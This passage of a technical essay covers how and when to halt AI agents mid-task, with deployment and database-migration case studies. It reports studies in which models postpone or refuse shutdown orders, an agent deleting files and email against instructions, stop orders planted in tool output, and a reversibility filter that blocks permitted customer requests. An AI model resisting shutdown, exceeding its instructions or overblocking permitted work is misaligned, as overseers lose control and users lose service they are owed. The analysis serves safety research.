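2. Kubernetes runs any preparatory clean-up code that the developer has supplied.
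3. It sends the program a signal that requests an orderly exit.
4. When the grace period ends, it kills whatever is still running.

If the preparatory code is still running when time runs out, it gets one two-second extension. This gives the program a chance to tidy up, and the operator can still count on it stopping eventually.

A grace period protects a task only if it is longer than the wait for the next safe point. Suppose an agent has a 90-second stretch of work that it shouldn't leave half done. With a 30-second grace period, the system will kill the agent partway through if the stop order arrives in the first 60 seconds. A 90-second grace period would prevent this, but a stuck or misbehaving agent could also run for 90 seconds after the order. Thirty seconds is plenty for a database write, but a single model call can take longer.

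### Where agent software lets a stop land

Makers of agent software use "interrupt" for both a pause that a programmer plans in advance and a stop that somebody orders while the agent is running.

Planned pauses happen at predictable points. *Interrupts*, from the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit, describes pauses just before a tool call and pauses written into the tool itself. In its example, the agent asks a person before it deletes files. Other tools called at the same time still run, so a pause before a deletion would not delay a simultaneous payment.

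LangGraph allows a pause anywhere in a step's code, but when it resumes, it reruns the step from the first line. If the step charges a card and then pauses for approval, it charges the card again once approved. LangChain advises programmers to put actions like this after the pause or in a separate step, and to make anything before the pause safe to repeat.

Ordered stops vary more in timing. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents stops a run immediately by default, but developers can choose to let the current turn finish first. CloudWeGo's toolkit, Eino, can delay a cancellation. CloudWeGo advises developers always to set a time limit on the delay, because an agent stuck in a long call may never finish that call.

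AgentScope can stop an agent at any stage of a model call or a tool call. It guarantees that the agent's context will be consistent afterwards, so the user can continue with a new message. This guarantee doesn't cover outside services. If the agent is paused while an outside tool is running, AgentScope records the tool's result as interrupted by the user. The tool may have finished anyway, so a model that reads "interrupted" might repeat a payment.

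Systems also differ in whether an interruption reaches helper agents by default. In Eino, a cancellation reaches only the main agent unless the developer chooses otherwise. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents for its customers, an interrupt reaches every active thread in the session unless the sender specifies a single thread.

A stop button may only send a message. When a user clicks "stop" in the workplace chat service Slack, Slack sends an *agent_session_stopped event* to the company that provides the agent. That company's software is then supposed to halt the work, clean up and confirm.

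### When one rule spans several calls

Stopping between tool calls avoids cutting off a call in progress, but it can still break a rule that takes several calls to maintain. Between steps 3 and 4 of the billing move, the charge has succeeded, the agent has read the reply and the next call hasn't begun. Any of these toolkits would treat that as a clean boundary, even though the firm is billing its customers twice at that point.

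A developer could combine the two steps in a single tool called "switch provider", which starts the new billing and then closes the old account. The software would have no boundary between the steps at which to stop. The tool would also have to defer cancellations while it runs, as a POSIX thread can, and would need a time limit in case the old provider's website is down. If it reaches that limit, the tool should suspend the new billing before it exits.

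Requesting both calls at once would be worse, because the charge could fail while the closure succeeded, leaving nobody billing the customers. Eino's option to stop after the current tool calls would not prevent this, since it would only wait for both calls to finish.

It is reasonable to delay a stop for ten seconds, but not for the hours it could take to start the billing for 10,000 customers. It is better to move one customer at a time, starting the new billing and then cancelling the old billing before going on to the next customer. At two seconds each, the whole job takes about five and a half hours, but the agent reaches a safe interruption point every two seconds. If somebody stops it after 4,000 customers, the new provider bills those 4,000 and the old one bills the other 6,000. Every customer pays once, and the firm can leave things that way for weeks as long as it keeps both accounts.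 This works only if both providers let the firm start and cancel billing for individual customers.

### Weighing a few more steps against stopping now

When an agent is not at a safe point, somebody has to decide whether to let it reach one. Let k be the number of further steps the agent takes, h the expected harm of each further step, and R(k) the harm done by the state it leaves. The best choice of k is the one that minimises

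k · h + R(k).

Suppose a stop order arrives just after step 3 of the original billing move. To reach a better state, the agent must still check that the new billing works and then close the old account. Checking changes nothing for the customers, so R is 50 now, 50 after one more step and 5 after two.

| Further steps | Harm of the state left | Total if h is 10 | Total if h is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
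| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 85 |

If h is 10, the agent should take both steps, for a total of 25 instead of the 50 from stopping at once. If h is 40, it should stop at once, because taking both steps would bring the total to 85. Taking only one more step is never the best choice. Stopping at once becomes the better choice when h passes 22.5, so a rough estimate of h is often enough.

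The value of h depends mostly on why somebody wants to stop. If the month's budget has run out, two more steps cost a little money. If an attacker may have taken control of the agent, each step could be disastrous. Suppose a hijacked agent would do harm worth 1,000 at every step. Then h is 10 if the chance of a hijack is 1 per cent, and 40 if it is 4 per cent. An immediate stop becomes the better choice once the chance reaches just 2.25 per cent, even though it leaves customers paying twice.

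The reason for the stop also affects R. The figure of 5 applies if the firm still wants to move. If it has changed its mind, closing the old account for good might do harm of 200, so the agent should avoid that step and consider only steps that reverse the move. If cancelling the new billing and refunding the customers takes two steps and leaves harm of 10, the total with h at 10 is 30, which is still better than stopping now.

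R also depends on how long the stop lasts. Suppose the 50 stands for five days of double billing at 10 a day, and the 5 for five days at 1 a day. If the stop lasts only one day, stopping now costs 10, while taking two more steps first costs 20 + 1 = 21. An agent can therefore stop for a short pause at a point that would be unacceptable for a long one.

Finally, the two steps may fail, which would leave the harm of the state at 50. With h at 10, carrying on is worthwhile only if the steps have at least a 44 per cent chance of success. An agent that has run out of budget very likely meets that threshold, but one that has been behaving strangely probably does not. Any estimates of these numbers from an agent under suspicion are also unreliable.

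A developer can list the safe points in a task before the agent runs, because an operator is unlikely to work them out during an emergency. The developer can then give the operator two controls, one to stop at the next safe point and one to stop immediately.

### Crash-only software

Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, took the opposite approach and designed software that can be killed safely at any moment. Their programs have no shutdown procedure, so the only way to stop one is to crash it. Starting one always runs its recovery code.

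The argument for crash-only design is that every program eventually crashes, so it needs to be able to recover anyway. A separate procedure for orderly shutdown adds code that can have bugs. Recovery code usually runs so rarely that its faults go unnoticed, whereas a crash-only program runs it at every start. The switch that kills the program is also outside it and uses none of its code, so a faulty program can't block it.

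Recovering from a crash can be faster than shutting down cleanly and restarting. In a comparison Candea and Fox call casual, Windows XP took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but 48 seconds to come back after a crash. The other two systems they timed also came back faster after a crash, and no important data was lost.

A crash-only program keeps everything important in a separate store, such as a database, so that it can survive being killed at any instant. It holds resources on leases and sets a time limit on every exchange with another program. Each request carries the information needed to process it and a label showing whether it is safe to repeat, so a restarted program can pick up where the old one stopped. In a test with deliberate faults, an early prototype that restarted faulty components individually completed 78 per cent more requests than a version that did not.

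An agent doesn't need chosen stopping points for work on its own files if its software logs each result before moving on and someone can restore its sandbox from a checkpoint. An operator who distrusts the agent can also kill it without its cooperation, which is a major advantage of this setup.

The approach fails for external effects. Restoring the billing agent's own records, for example, doesn't undo the double billing. Candea and Fox limited the approach to systems inside one data centre and under one administration, with fairly short tasks and mostly repeatable requests. For a request that isn't safe to repeat, they suggest rolling it back, compensating for it or tolerating the inconsistency.

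Crash-only design also depends on the program restarting soon, because recovery runs at startup. Programs usually do restart soon after a crash, but after a deliberate stop the operator may not want a restart for days, if ever, and until then nothing repairs the state the program left.

Crash recovery and chosen stopping points work well together. An agent needs crash recovery however its developers handle orderly stops, because power can fail at any point in a task. Developers can then reserve chosen stopping points for the few stretches of a task in which outside systems are temporarily in a bad state.

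### Marking irreversible actions in advance

Some developers would rather catch a dangerous action before it begins. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that estimates, before each tool call that would change something, whether anybody could reverse the change. A person first writes an entry for every tool, with a number for how confident they are in it. The program then gives each action a score between 0 and 1, according to one of five descriptions:

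- Another tool reverses the action exactly. The score is the confidence.
- A tool can reverse the action while some condition holds. The score is the confidence if the condition holds now, and otherwise 0.
- Another action compensates for it at a loss. The score is the confidence times (1 − loss).
- The action uses something up for good. The score is 0.
- The action has an effect outside the system. The score is 0.

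A series of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. For example, with a confidence of 0.95, a booking that loses 10 per cent if cancelled scores 0.855 and goes ahead. With a 20 per cent loss, it scores 0.76 and POLAR blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the simulated customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, with six models and three kinds of business. Average reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. The gains were largest on airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18. The other two, which did best without POLAR, got worse, one falling from 0.66 to 0.54. Results on retail tasks were mostly poor, and one model's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers were allowed to request.

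Judging reversibility may not have caused the gains. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues cut the entries back until POLAR refused almost every change, and reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents may do better simply because something stops them from acting. Reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody checked whether the blocked actions would have been harmful.

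Reversibility is in any case a different question from whether an agent can safely stop, as the original order of the billing move illustrates:

| Step | Can the firm reverse it? | Can the agent safely stop afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the new account | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Copy the customer records | In part | For some days |
| 3. Start the new billing | At a cost | No |
| 4. Close the old account | No | For a few hours |
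| 5. Email the customers | No | Yes |

Stopping after step 3 leaves the job in its worst state, even though step 3 is reversible and step 4 is not. If a developer makes the agent wait for approval only before irreversible actions, it will wait between steps 3 and 4, and customers will keep paying twice until the manager answers. Before step 3, the agent should ask for permission to do both steps.

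## Who decides when a stop takes effect

An agent that keeps working after a stop order may be waiting for a safe interruption point or resisting being stopped. Suppose a manager orders the billing agent to stop just after step 3, when both providers are charging customers. Twenty seconds later, the agent asks the old provider to close the account. It may be trying to end the double billing, or it may be ignoring the order and carrying on with the job. The request is irreversible and looks the same to the manager in both cases.

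She could have insisted on an immediate halt, in which the agent takes no further action after the order, or allowed an orderly one, in which it first brings the work to an acceptable state. There are good arguments for both policies, but they have weak premises.

### The argument for stopping at once

People often stop an agent because it may have gone wrong, such as when an attacker has hijacked it or it is deleting the wrong files. Other times, the budget has run out or the user has changed her mind. The person giving the order usually knows the reason, but the agent may not.

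The next premise is that a faulty agent can't be trusted to judge whether it should continue. This is clearly right for a hijacked agent, since the attacker would have it ask for more time. The premise is weaker if the agent only misunderstood the request. An agent that is moving the firm to the wrong provider may still be able to report exactly which accounts it has opened.

Finally, an agent can abuse a delay. It could report at every step that it is one step away from a safe point, especially if its training rewarded finished tasks. Routine delays also hide resistance, because if every agent takes a minute to stop, an operator can't tell during that minute which one is ignoring her. This seems the strongest premise. It counts against letting the agent choose how long the delay lasts, but it doesn't rule out a short delay set by someone else.

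### The argument for letting the agent finish tidying up

The argument for delaying a stop is that leaving a task half done can cause harm. In the billing move, each day the work stays half done, more customers pay twice. Carey and Everitt's caution condition, that stopping an agent should do no harm on average, fails if the agent is stopped at that stage often enough. But many tasks have no point where stopping does this kind of harm. A coding agent stopped in its own sandbox leaves some half-edited files, which hardly justifies a delay. Similarly, Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because the right response to a shutdown request may depend on them.

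Another argument for an orderly halt is that the agent often has the best information about its own work, though a log outside the agent can hold most of that information.

The argument also holds only if finishing the remaining steps would do less harm than leaving the task partly done. In the earlier stopping calculation, a 2.25 per cent chance of a hijack was enough to make stopping immediately the better choice.

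Much of the dispute seems to rest on a further, seldom stated premise that only the agent can do the cleanup. This premise is false wherever a separate recovery manager can do it after the operator has killed the agent.

### How often agents keep working after a stop order

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tests what agents do when a stop order arrives mid-task. Biyani and colleagues truncated records of agents at work, inserted a stop order and asked a model to respond. They used 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, six wordings of the order and ten positions in each record.

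The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for the order's digital signature to be checked to see whether it came from the authorised operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent in all three settings.

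Unfinished work was a common reason for not complying. Between a quarter and a third of the non-compliant responses that the researchers classified either put the task first or described it as nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that the order was genuine but still postponed the shutdown, saying its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". When the same model was told that its budget was almost gone and that it must stop, it decided to hurry. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was suspicion of the order, at 39 per cent. On SWE-bench, about half the responses gave no reason. The models' stated reasons may not be what caused their behaviour.

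An operator who watches only for refusals would miss much of the non-compliance. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models issued the next command without refusing or asking for time. On SWE-chat, however, 70.5 per cent of non-compliant responses were open postponements or refusals.

### Checking who sent the order

An agent is sometimes right to suspect a stop order, because an attacker can plant one. Biyani and colleagues hid a fake emergency halt message in files and database results that the agent would read during its task. They also tested the genuine orders without a signature or named operator. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

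| Model | Didn't comply with a genuine order, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted order, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
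| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models had no way to check whether a stop order was genuine, those that obeyed genuine orders most readily also tended to obey planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted orders. In the billing move, an attacker could do real damage by planting a stop order in the new provider's reply to step 3 and halting the agent while both providers were charging.

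In most cases, models complied much more often when they were given the signature check. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the same change also named a trusted operator and added a reminder to each order. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the order was genuine.

### Why these figures can't settle the dispute

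*ShutdownMod* counts a request for delay as non-compliance. This is a fair measure of obedience, because all six orders told the agent to stop immediately. But an agent that wants ten seconds to release a lock gets the same score as one that wants to finish the whole job. On SWE-chat, 18.5 per cent of the classified responses accepted the order, asked for no extra time and mentioned no unfinished work, but chose the command for postponing.

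The researchers also blocked every task command, so the agents' proposed actions never ran, and the results don't show whether a delay would have left things safer. The tasks were all software work, where a halt often leaves little harm outside the workspace. To compare the two policies, researchers would have to let some agents carry out their proposed clean-up in a simulated business, halt others at once, and measure the harm left in each case.

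### Unfinished tasks and clearer instructions

Earlier experiments had linked resistance to shutdown with unfinished work. Thorstad summarises one that Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026, in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to further problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

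Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate at which they resisted it to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with a stricter measure, which counted a run as compliant only if the model triggered the shutdown immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of runs at first, and in 84 per cent when the researchers told it that a shutdown might come and that it must allow it. When they made it explicit that shutdown took priority over the task and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. Compliance stayed at 100 per cent when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500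 runs each.

The DeepMind team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. This is plausible, since all three models shut down every time if the order came after they had submitted their answers. A critic replied below the post that the models may still reason that a shutdown gets in the way of their goals, but for now give more weight to explicit instructions. Developers can't write an instruction for every case where that reasoning might cause harm. Both explanations predict that an agent is most likely to continue when it is in the middle of a task.

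The clearer instructions also have a drawback for anyone who wants an orderly halt. Under DeepMind's measure, a model that saved its answers before shutting down would fail. If shutdown takes priority over everything, the agent should abandon its cleanup too. In the experiment that loses a few maths answers, but in the billing move it leaves customers paying twice. An instruction could be just as clear without being absolute, for example "when you receive a stop order, suspend the new billing, then stop, and do nothing else". Neither experiment included such an instruction.

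### Damage faster than a person can react

A delay of a few seconds in stopping an agent matters more when the agent works quickly. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. TechRadar's account is based on the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer available.

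The agent was rebuilding a test copy of the project. As SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains, the copy contained junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. It also deleted the Git history the developer would have needed to recover those files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone, and learned of the loss when the agent reported it afterwards.

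None of these accounts mentions a stop order, so the agent didn't defy one, and there was hardly time to give one. At an even rate, the agent deleted about 470 live files a second. If the developer had noticed after ten seconds and halted it instantly, it would already have deleted about 4,700 files. Given a further 30-second grace period with no limits on what it did, it would have deleted another 14,000.

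In the other well-known case, there was time to order the agent to stop, but the order didn't work. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her account in Fortune that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

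The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop and eventually ended the program at the machine. The agent had apparently lost her original instruction when its software compacted its context, shortening a long conversation to make room for more. Reports differ on whether the agent deleted the emails or only tried to, and they all depend on what Yue wrote.

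Her commands went to the agent as messages, so they could work only if the model read and acted on them. Ending the program did not depend on the model's response. If she had been able to end it remotely, she would not have had to run to the computer.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

An orderly halt can also do harm when nobody is resisting it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software classified the impact as a side collision, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over out of traffic. The taxi therefore drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath, and she was badly hurt.

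Pulling over is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. The car was carrying out a response that engineers had chosen in advance, and it had no motive to keep going. But the right response depended on what the car had hit, which its software misidentified. The following month, Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one.

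This weakens the premise that an agent knows its own work best. An agent may know its plan perfectly and still be wrong about the world, especially during a fault or collision, when its information is most likely to be wrong. For the same reason, fixing the clean-up in advance doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Each clean-up action needs a check of the facts it depends on, where possible against something other than the agent's own belief. If the check fails, the agent should stay still, provided that wrongly staying still would be less dangerous than wrongly acting. This was the case for a taxi with a person underneath, but it wouldn't be for a taxi stopped on a railway crossing.

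### A delay that the agent can't extend

A compromise is to fix the grace period and the permitted clean-up before the task begins, and have a separate program enforce both. The developer of the billing agent might write these rules for the five-step move:

| When the order comes | What may still happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| During steps 1 and 2 | Nothing | None needed |
| During or after step 3, before the request to close the old account | Confirm that the old account is still open, then suspend the new provider's monthly billing | 60 seconds |
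| During step 4 | Ask the old provider whether the account has closed; suspend the new billing only if it hasn't | 60 seconds |
| After step 4 | Nothing; a person decides about the emails | None needed |

The controlling program sits between the agent and the outside services and holds the passwords, so the agent can't act without it. When the order arrives, it works as follows:

1. It starts the clock and refuses every request that isn't on the list for the current step.
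2. It lets the permitted clean-up run, and records the result of each request.
3. When the clean-up is complete or the time runs out, it kills the agent and blocks all its access.
4. It passes anything unfinished to a recovery program or a person, together with the log.

The agent may report that it needs more time, but only a person can grant it. The operator also has a second control that skips the clean-up and kills the agent immediately. She should use it if she suspects a hijack or if the clean-up seems to be going wrong.

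The developer and the operator share the decision because they know different things. The developer has time to work out which states are harmful to stop in, and can consider losses to customers, who will have no say when the operator orders a stop. The operator knows why she wants to stop. The agent supplies information about the work but doesn't decide when it ends.

Limiting what an agent can do after a stop order matters as much as limiting how long it has. Kubernetes enforces its 30-second grace period from outside the program, but the program can still use that time for anything it already had permission to do. Under the rules in the table, an agent that ignores the order can at worst suspend the new billing, which the firm can switch back on. The request to close the old account would never reach the provider.

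For a short list like this, the agent doesn't need to do the clean-up. The controlling program can kill the agent as soon as the order arrives and send the two requests itself, so the agent halts immediately and the task still ends in an orderly way. The agent's help becomes useful when the clean-up requires judgement, such as working out which of several half-written documents a colleague can safely use.

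The design has gaps. Agents often choose their steps as they go, so a stop order may arrive when an agent is in a state that nobody listed. The safest default is probably to allow no further action and call a person, which leaves that state as it is until the person arrives. A request already in progress may still take effect after the kill. A wrong rule will also be enforced, as the Cruise taxi's was.

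### The duty to halt in a safe state

The EU's AI Act already contains a version of this compromise. It sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to control critical infrastructure. Under *Article 14* of the Act, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

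The wording rules out a button that reliably stops the system but leaves it dangerous. But it sets no time limit and doesn't specify who chooses between a quick halt and a safe one when the two conflict. It is also unclear whether the "safe state" covers only the system itself or also its effects elsewhere. If a firm took the narrower reading, a halted agent might comply while two outside providers kept charging the same people. The fixed rules for the billing move would satisfy either reading, although an agent that only moves a firm between billing providers would probably not count as high-risk.

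The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act to postpone it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* lists the section containing Article 14 among the postponed parts. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The extra time is meant to let the EU's standards committee finish the technical standards, which could specify more precisely what a safe halt requires.

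The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the amendment takes machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent duties into the EU's machinery rules instead.

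## Software deployments and database migrations stopped halfway

A busy website can't switch all its servers to a new program at once without going offline, so its operators usually update a few servers at a time while the others keep working. During this rolling update, the old and new versions run side by side. If somebody stops the agent in charge partway through, both versions keep running until somebody finishes the update or reverses it.

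### Old and new versions side by side

The old and new versions of a program can each work alone but fail when they run together. The Amazon Web Services guide *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes servers that send each other a heartbeat every five seconds to show that they are running. A server closes the connection if it receives no heartbeat for five seconds. If a new version sends its heartbeat every ten seconds, servers running the old version keep closing their connections to servers running the new one.

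Suppose eight servers are each connected to all the others, making 28 connections. After one server is updated, 7 connections join an old version to a new one. That number is 16 after four servers and 0 after all eight. At five minutes a server, connections between different versions keep dropping for 35 minutes. If an operator stops the update after the fourth server on Friday evening and nobody returns until Monday, more than half of all connections keep dropping all weekend. Reversing the update takes the servers back through the same mixtures of versions.

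Some changes also make it impossible to return to the old version. In another of the guide's examples, a new version compresses the data it saves. Once the new version has saved anything, the old one can't read all the data, even if every server goes back to running it.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital made trades that cost it more than $460 million, because an update had reached only seven of its eight servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, reconstructs what happened. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC (2013) announced that it would pay $12 million to settle.)

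The servers ran a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the stock exchanges. An old feature of the program, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was full.

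1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
2. A technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no rule that a second person should check, and nobody noticed.
3. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
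4. Trading opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending out small orders however many shares it had already traded.
5. Staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

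In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

Removing the new code made things worse because it restored only part of the earlier situation. Before the update, no orders carried the flag. Now they kept arriving with it, and in the old code the flag triggered Power Peg. The engineer mcfunley argues more generally in *You can’t have a rollback button* that a running web application has only a current state, which includes everything the code interacts with, so there is no old version to return to.

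Completing the deployment by copying the new code to the eighth server would have removed the fault. Disconnecting the system from the market would have stopped the losses from growing while staff looked for the fault. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so an immediate halt would have saved a great deal of money. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

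An agent killed after the seventh server would have left the same mixture of code as this update, which nobody interrupted. An interruption might even have been safer, because somebody would have known the work was unfinished.

### Amazon's competing updates

The October 2025 disruption of DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on, began when a program fell behind and then carried on from an outdated check. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into machine addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly produces new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the lists independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Each Enactor checked once that its list was newer than the last one applied, then applied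 it to the directory entries one by one.

Late on 19 October, two Enactors got in each other's way:

1. Enactor A made its check and started work, but ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner produced many newer lists, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them to every entry.
3. B started a clean-up that deletes lists much older than its own.
4. At the same time, A reached the main entry for the Northern Virginia region and overwrote B's list with its own, much older one.
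5. B's clean-up deleted A's list because of its age. The main entry was now using that list, so it lost all its addresses.

New connections to DynamoDB in the region failed. The automation couldn't repair the entry because the deletion had left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked every Enactor from applying another list. Engineers had to correct it by hand and restored the directory after just over two and a half hours.

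Each change to the directory was an atomic transaction, but the check and the changes that relied on it were not in a single transaction. Enactor A was like an agent that someone pauses on Friday and resumes on Monday without checking what has changed. A second check just before overwriting the entry would have reduced the risk of acting on outdated information. To eliminate that risk, the directory would have had to reject any list older than the one in use.

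The outage also showed that a long stop can leave thousands of leases to renew at once. EC2, the Amazon service that rents out computers, has a manager that keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. Each renewal requires DynamoDB, so many leases lapsed during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the manager had so many leases to re-establish that its attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's machines, and they had restored all the leases three hours after DynamoDB returned.

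### Three statements, two kinds of database

A migration changes the structure of a database, such as its tables and columns, and often the data too. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can run most structural changes inside a transaction and undo them if the transaction fails. Others, including MySQL, commit each structural change immediately.

Suppose a table of subscriptions has a column called "fee". The old program reads that column, while the new one expects two columns, "amount" and "currency". The migration has three statements:

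1. Rename "fee" to "amount".
2. Add an empty column called "currency".
3. Fill "currency" with "USD" in every row.

| Killed after | All three in one transaction, not yet committed | Each statement committed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | The database restores "fee", and the old program works | The old program can't find "fee", and the new one can't find "currency" |
| Statement 2 | The same | The old program can't find "fee", and the new one finds every currency blank |
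| Statement 3 | The same | The new program works |

In the middle rows of the last column, the database has a structure that neither program was written for. Rerunning the migration from the top fails at statement 1, because there is no "fee" to rename. Somebody has to find out which statements took effect and continue from there. A programmer can make the whole migration safe to repeat by having each statement first check whether its change has already been made, for example by adding the column only if it doesn't exist.

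The transaction protects the database if the agent is killed, but a paused agent may hold the transaction open and keep the table locked. The transaction also doesn't help while some servers are still running the old program. When it commits, "fee" disappears for every server at once, and those servers start to fail.

### Expand, then contract

Engineers avoid this problem by adding the new structure beside the old one, moving over gradually and removing the old structure last. The method is called expand-and-contract. Renaming "fee" to "amount" then takes five steps:

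1. **Add.** Create an empty "amount" column beside "fee".
2. **Write to both.** Update the servers so that they save every change in both columns but still read "fee".
3. **Copy.** For every row in which the columns differ, copy "fee" into "amount".
4. **Switch reads.** Update the servers so that they read "amount" but still write to both.
5. **Remove.** Update the servers so that they no longer use "fee" at all, then delete the column.

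| If the work stops during | State of "fee" | State of "amount" | Why customers notice nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Correct | Missing or empty | Every server reads "fee" |
| Step 2 | Correct | Correct in some rows | Every server reads "fee" |
| Step 3 | Correct | Filling up | Every server reads "fee" |
| Step 4 | Correct | Correct | Each server reads one column or the other, and both are right |
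| Step 5, before the deletion | Going out of date | Correct | Every server reads "amount" |

Stopping at any point before the deletion leaves the service working, even if half the servers are on one version and half on the next. The copying can also stop and restart, because repeating it changes only rows that still differ.

Each step has to finish before the next one starts. During step 2, an updated server might save a fee of $30 in both columns, and then a server still running the old program might raise "fee" to $35 and leave "amount" at $30. The copying will correct that row if it starts after every server writes to both columns. If it starts earlier, an old server could change the fee again after the copy, and the customer's bill would be wrong from step 4 onwards.

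Rolling back gets harder shortly before the deletion. Once some servers have stopped writing to "fee", reading from it again would bring back old prices, so somebody would first have to copy "amount" into "fee". After the deletion, the migration can't be reversed. A forgotten server, like Knight's eighth, would also begin to fail at that point, so an agent should confirm the version on every server and get a person's approval before it deletes anything.

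This approach takes three rounds of updates instead of one, and it is tempting to leave the last step undone because an unused column does no harm for weeks. But leftover code or data can still cause damage much later, as Power Peg did after nine harmless years.

### How F1 keeps every pair of versions safe

Google proved that this kind of gradual change works for F1, the database that held the data for its advertising business. F1 ran on hundreds of servers that shared the same data. Google couldn't take it offline and had no reliable list of which servers were running, so it couldn't switch them all at once. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) explains how servers with different versions of the schema, the description of the database's structure, could corrupt the data.

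In one example, a schema change adds an index, a separate list that speeds up searches. A server with the new schema inserts a customer and adds an entry to the index. A server with the old schema then deletes the customer but leaves the entry, because its schema has no index. Searches that use the index find a customer who has been deleted, and the error remains after every server has the new schema.

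F1 therefore introduces an index in four states:

- **Absent:** servers ignore the index.
- **Delete-only:** servers remove entries from the index but never add any.
- **Write-only:** servers add and remove entries but don't use the index for searches.
- **Public:** servers use the index for everything.

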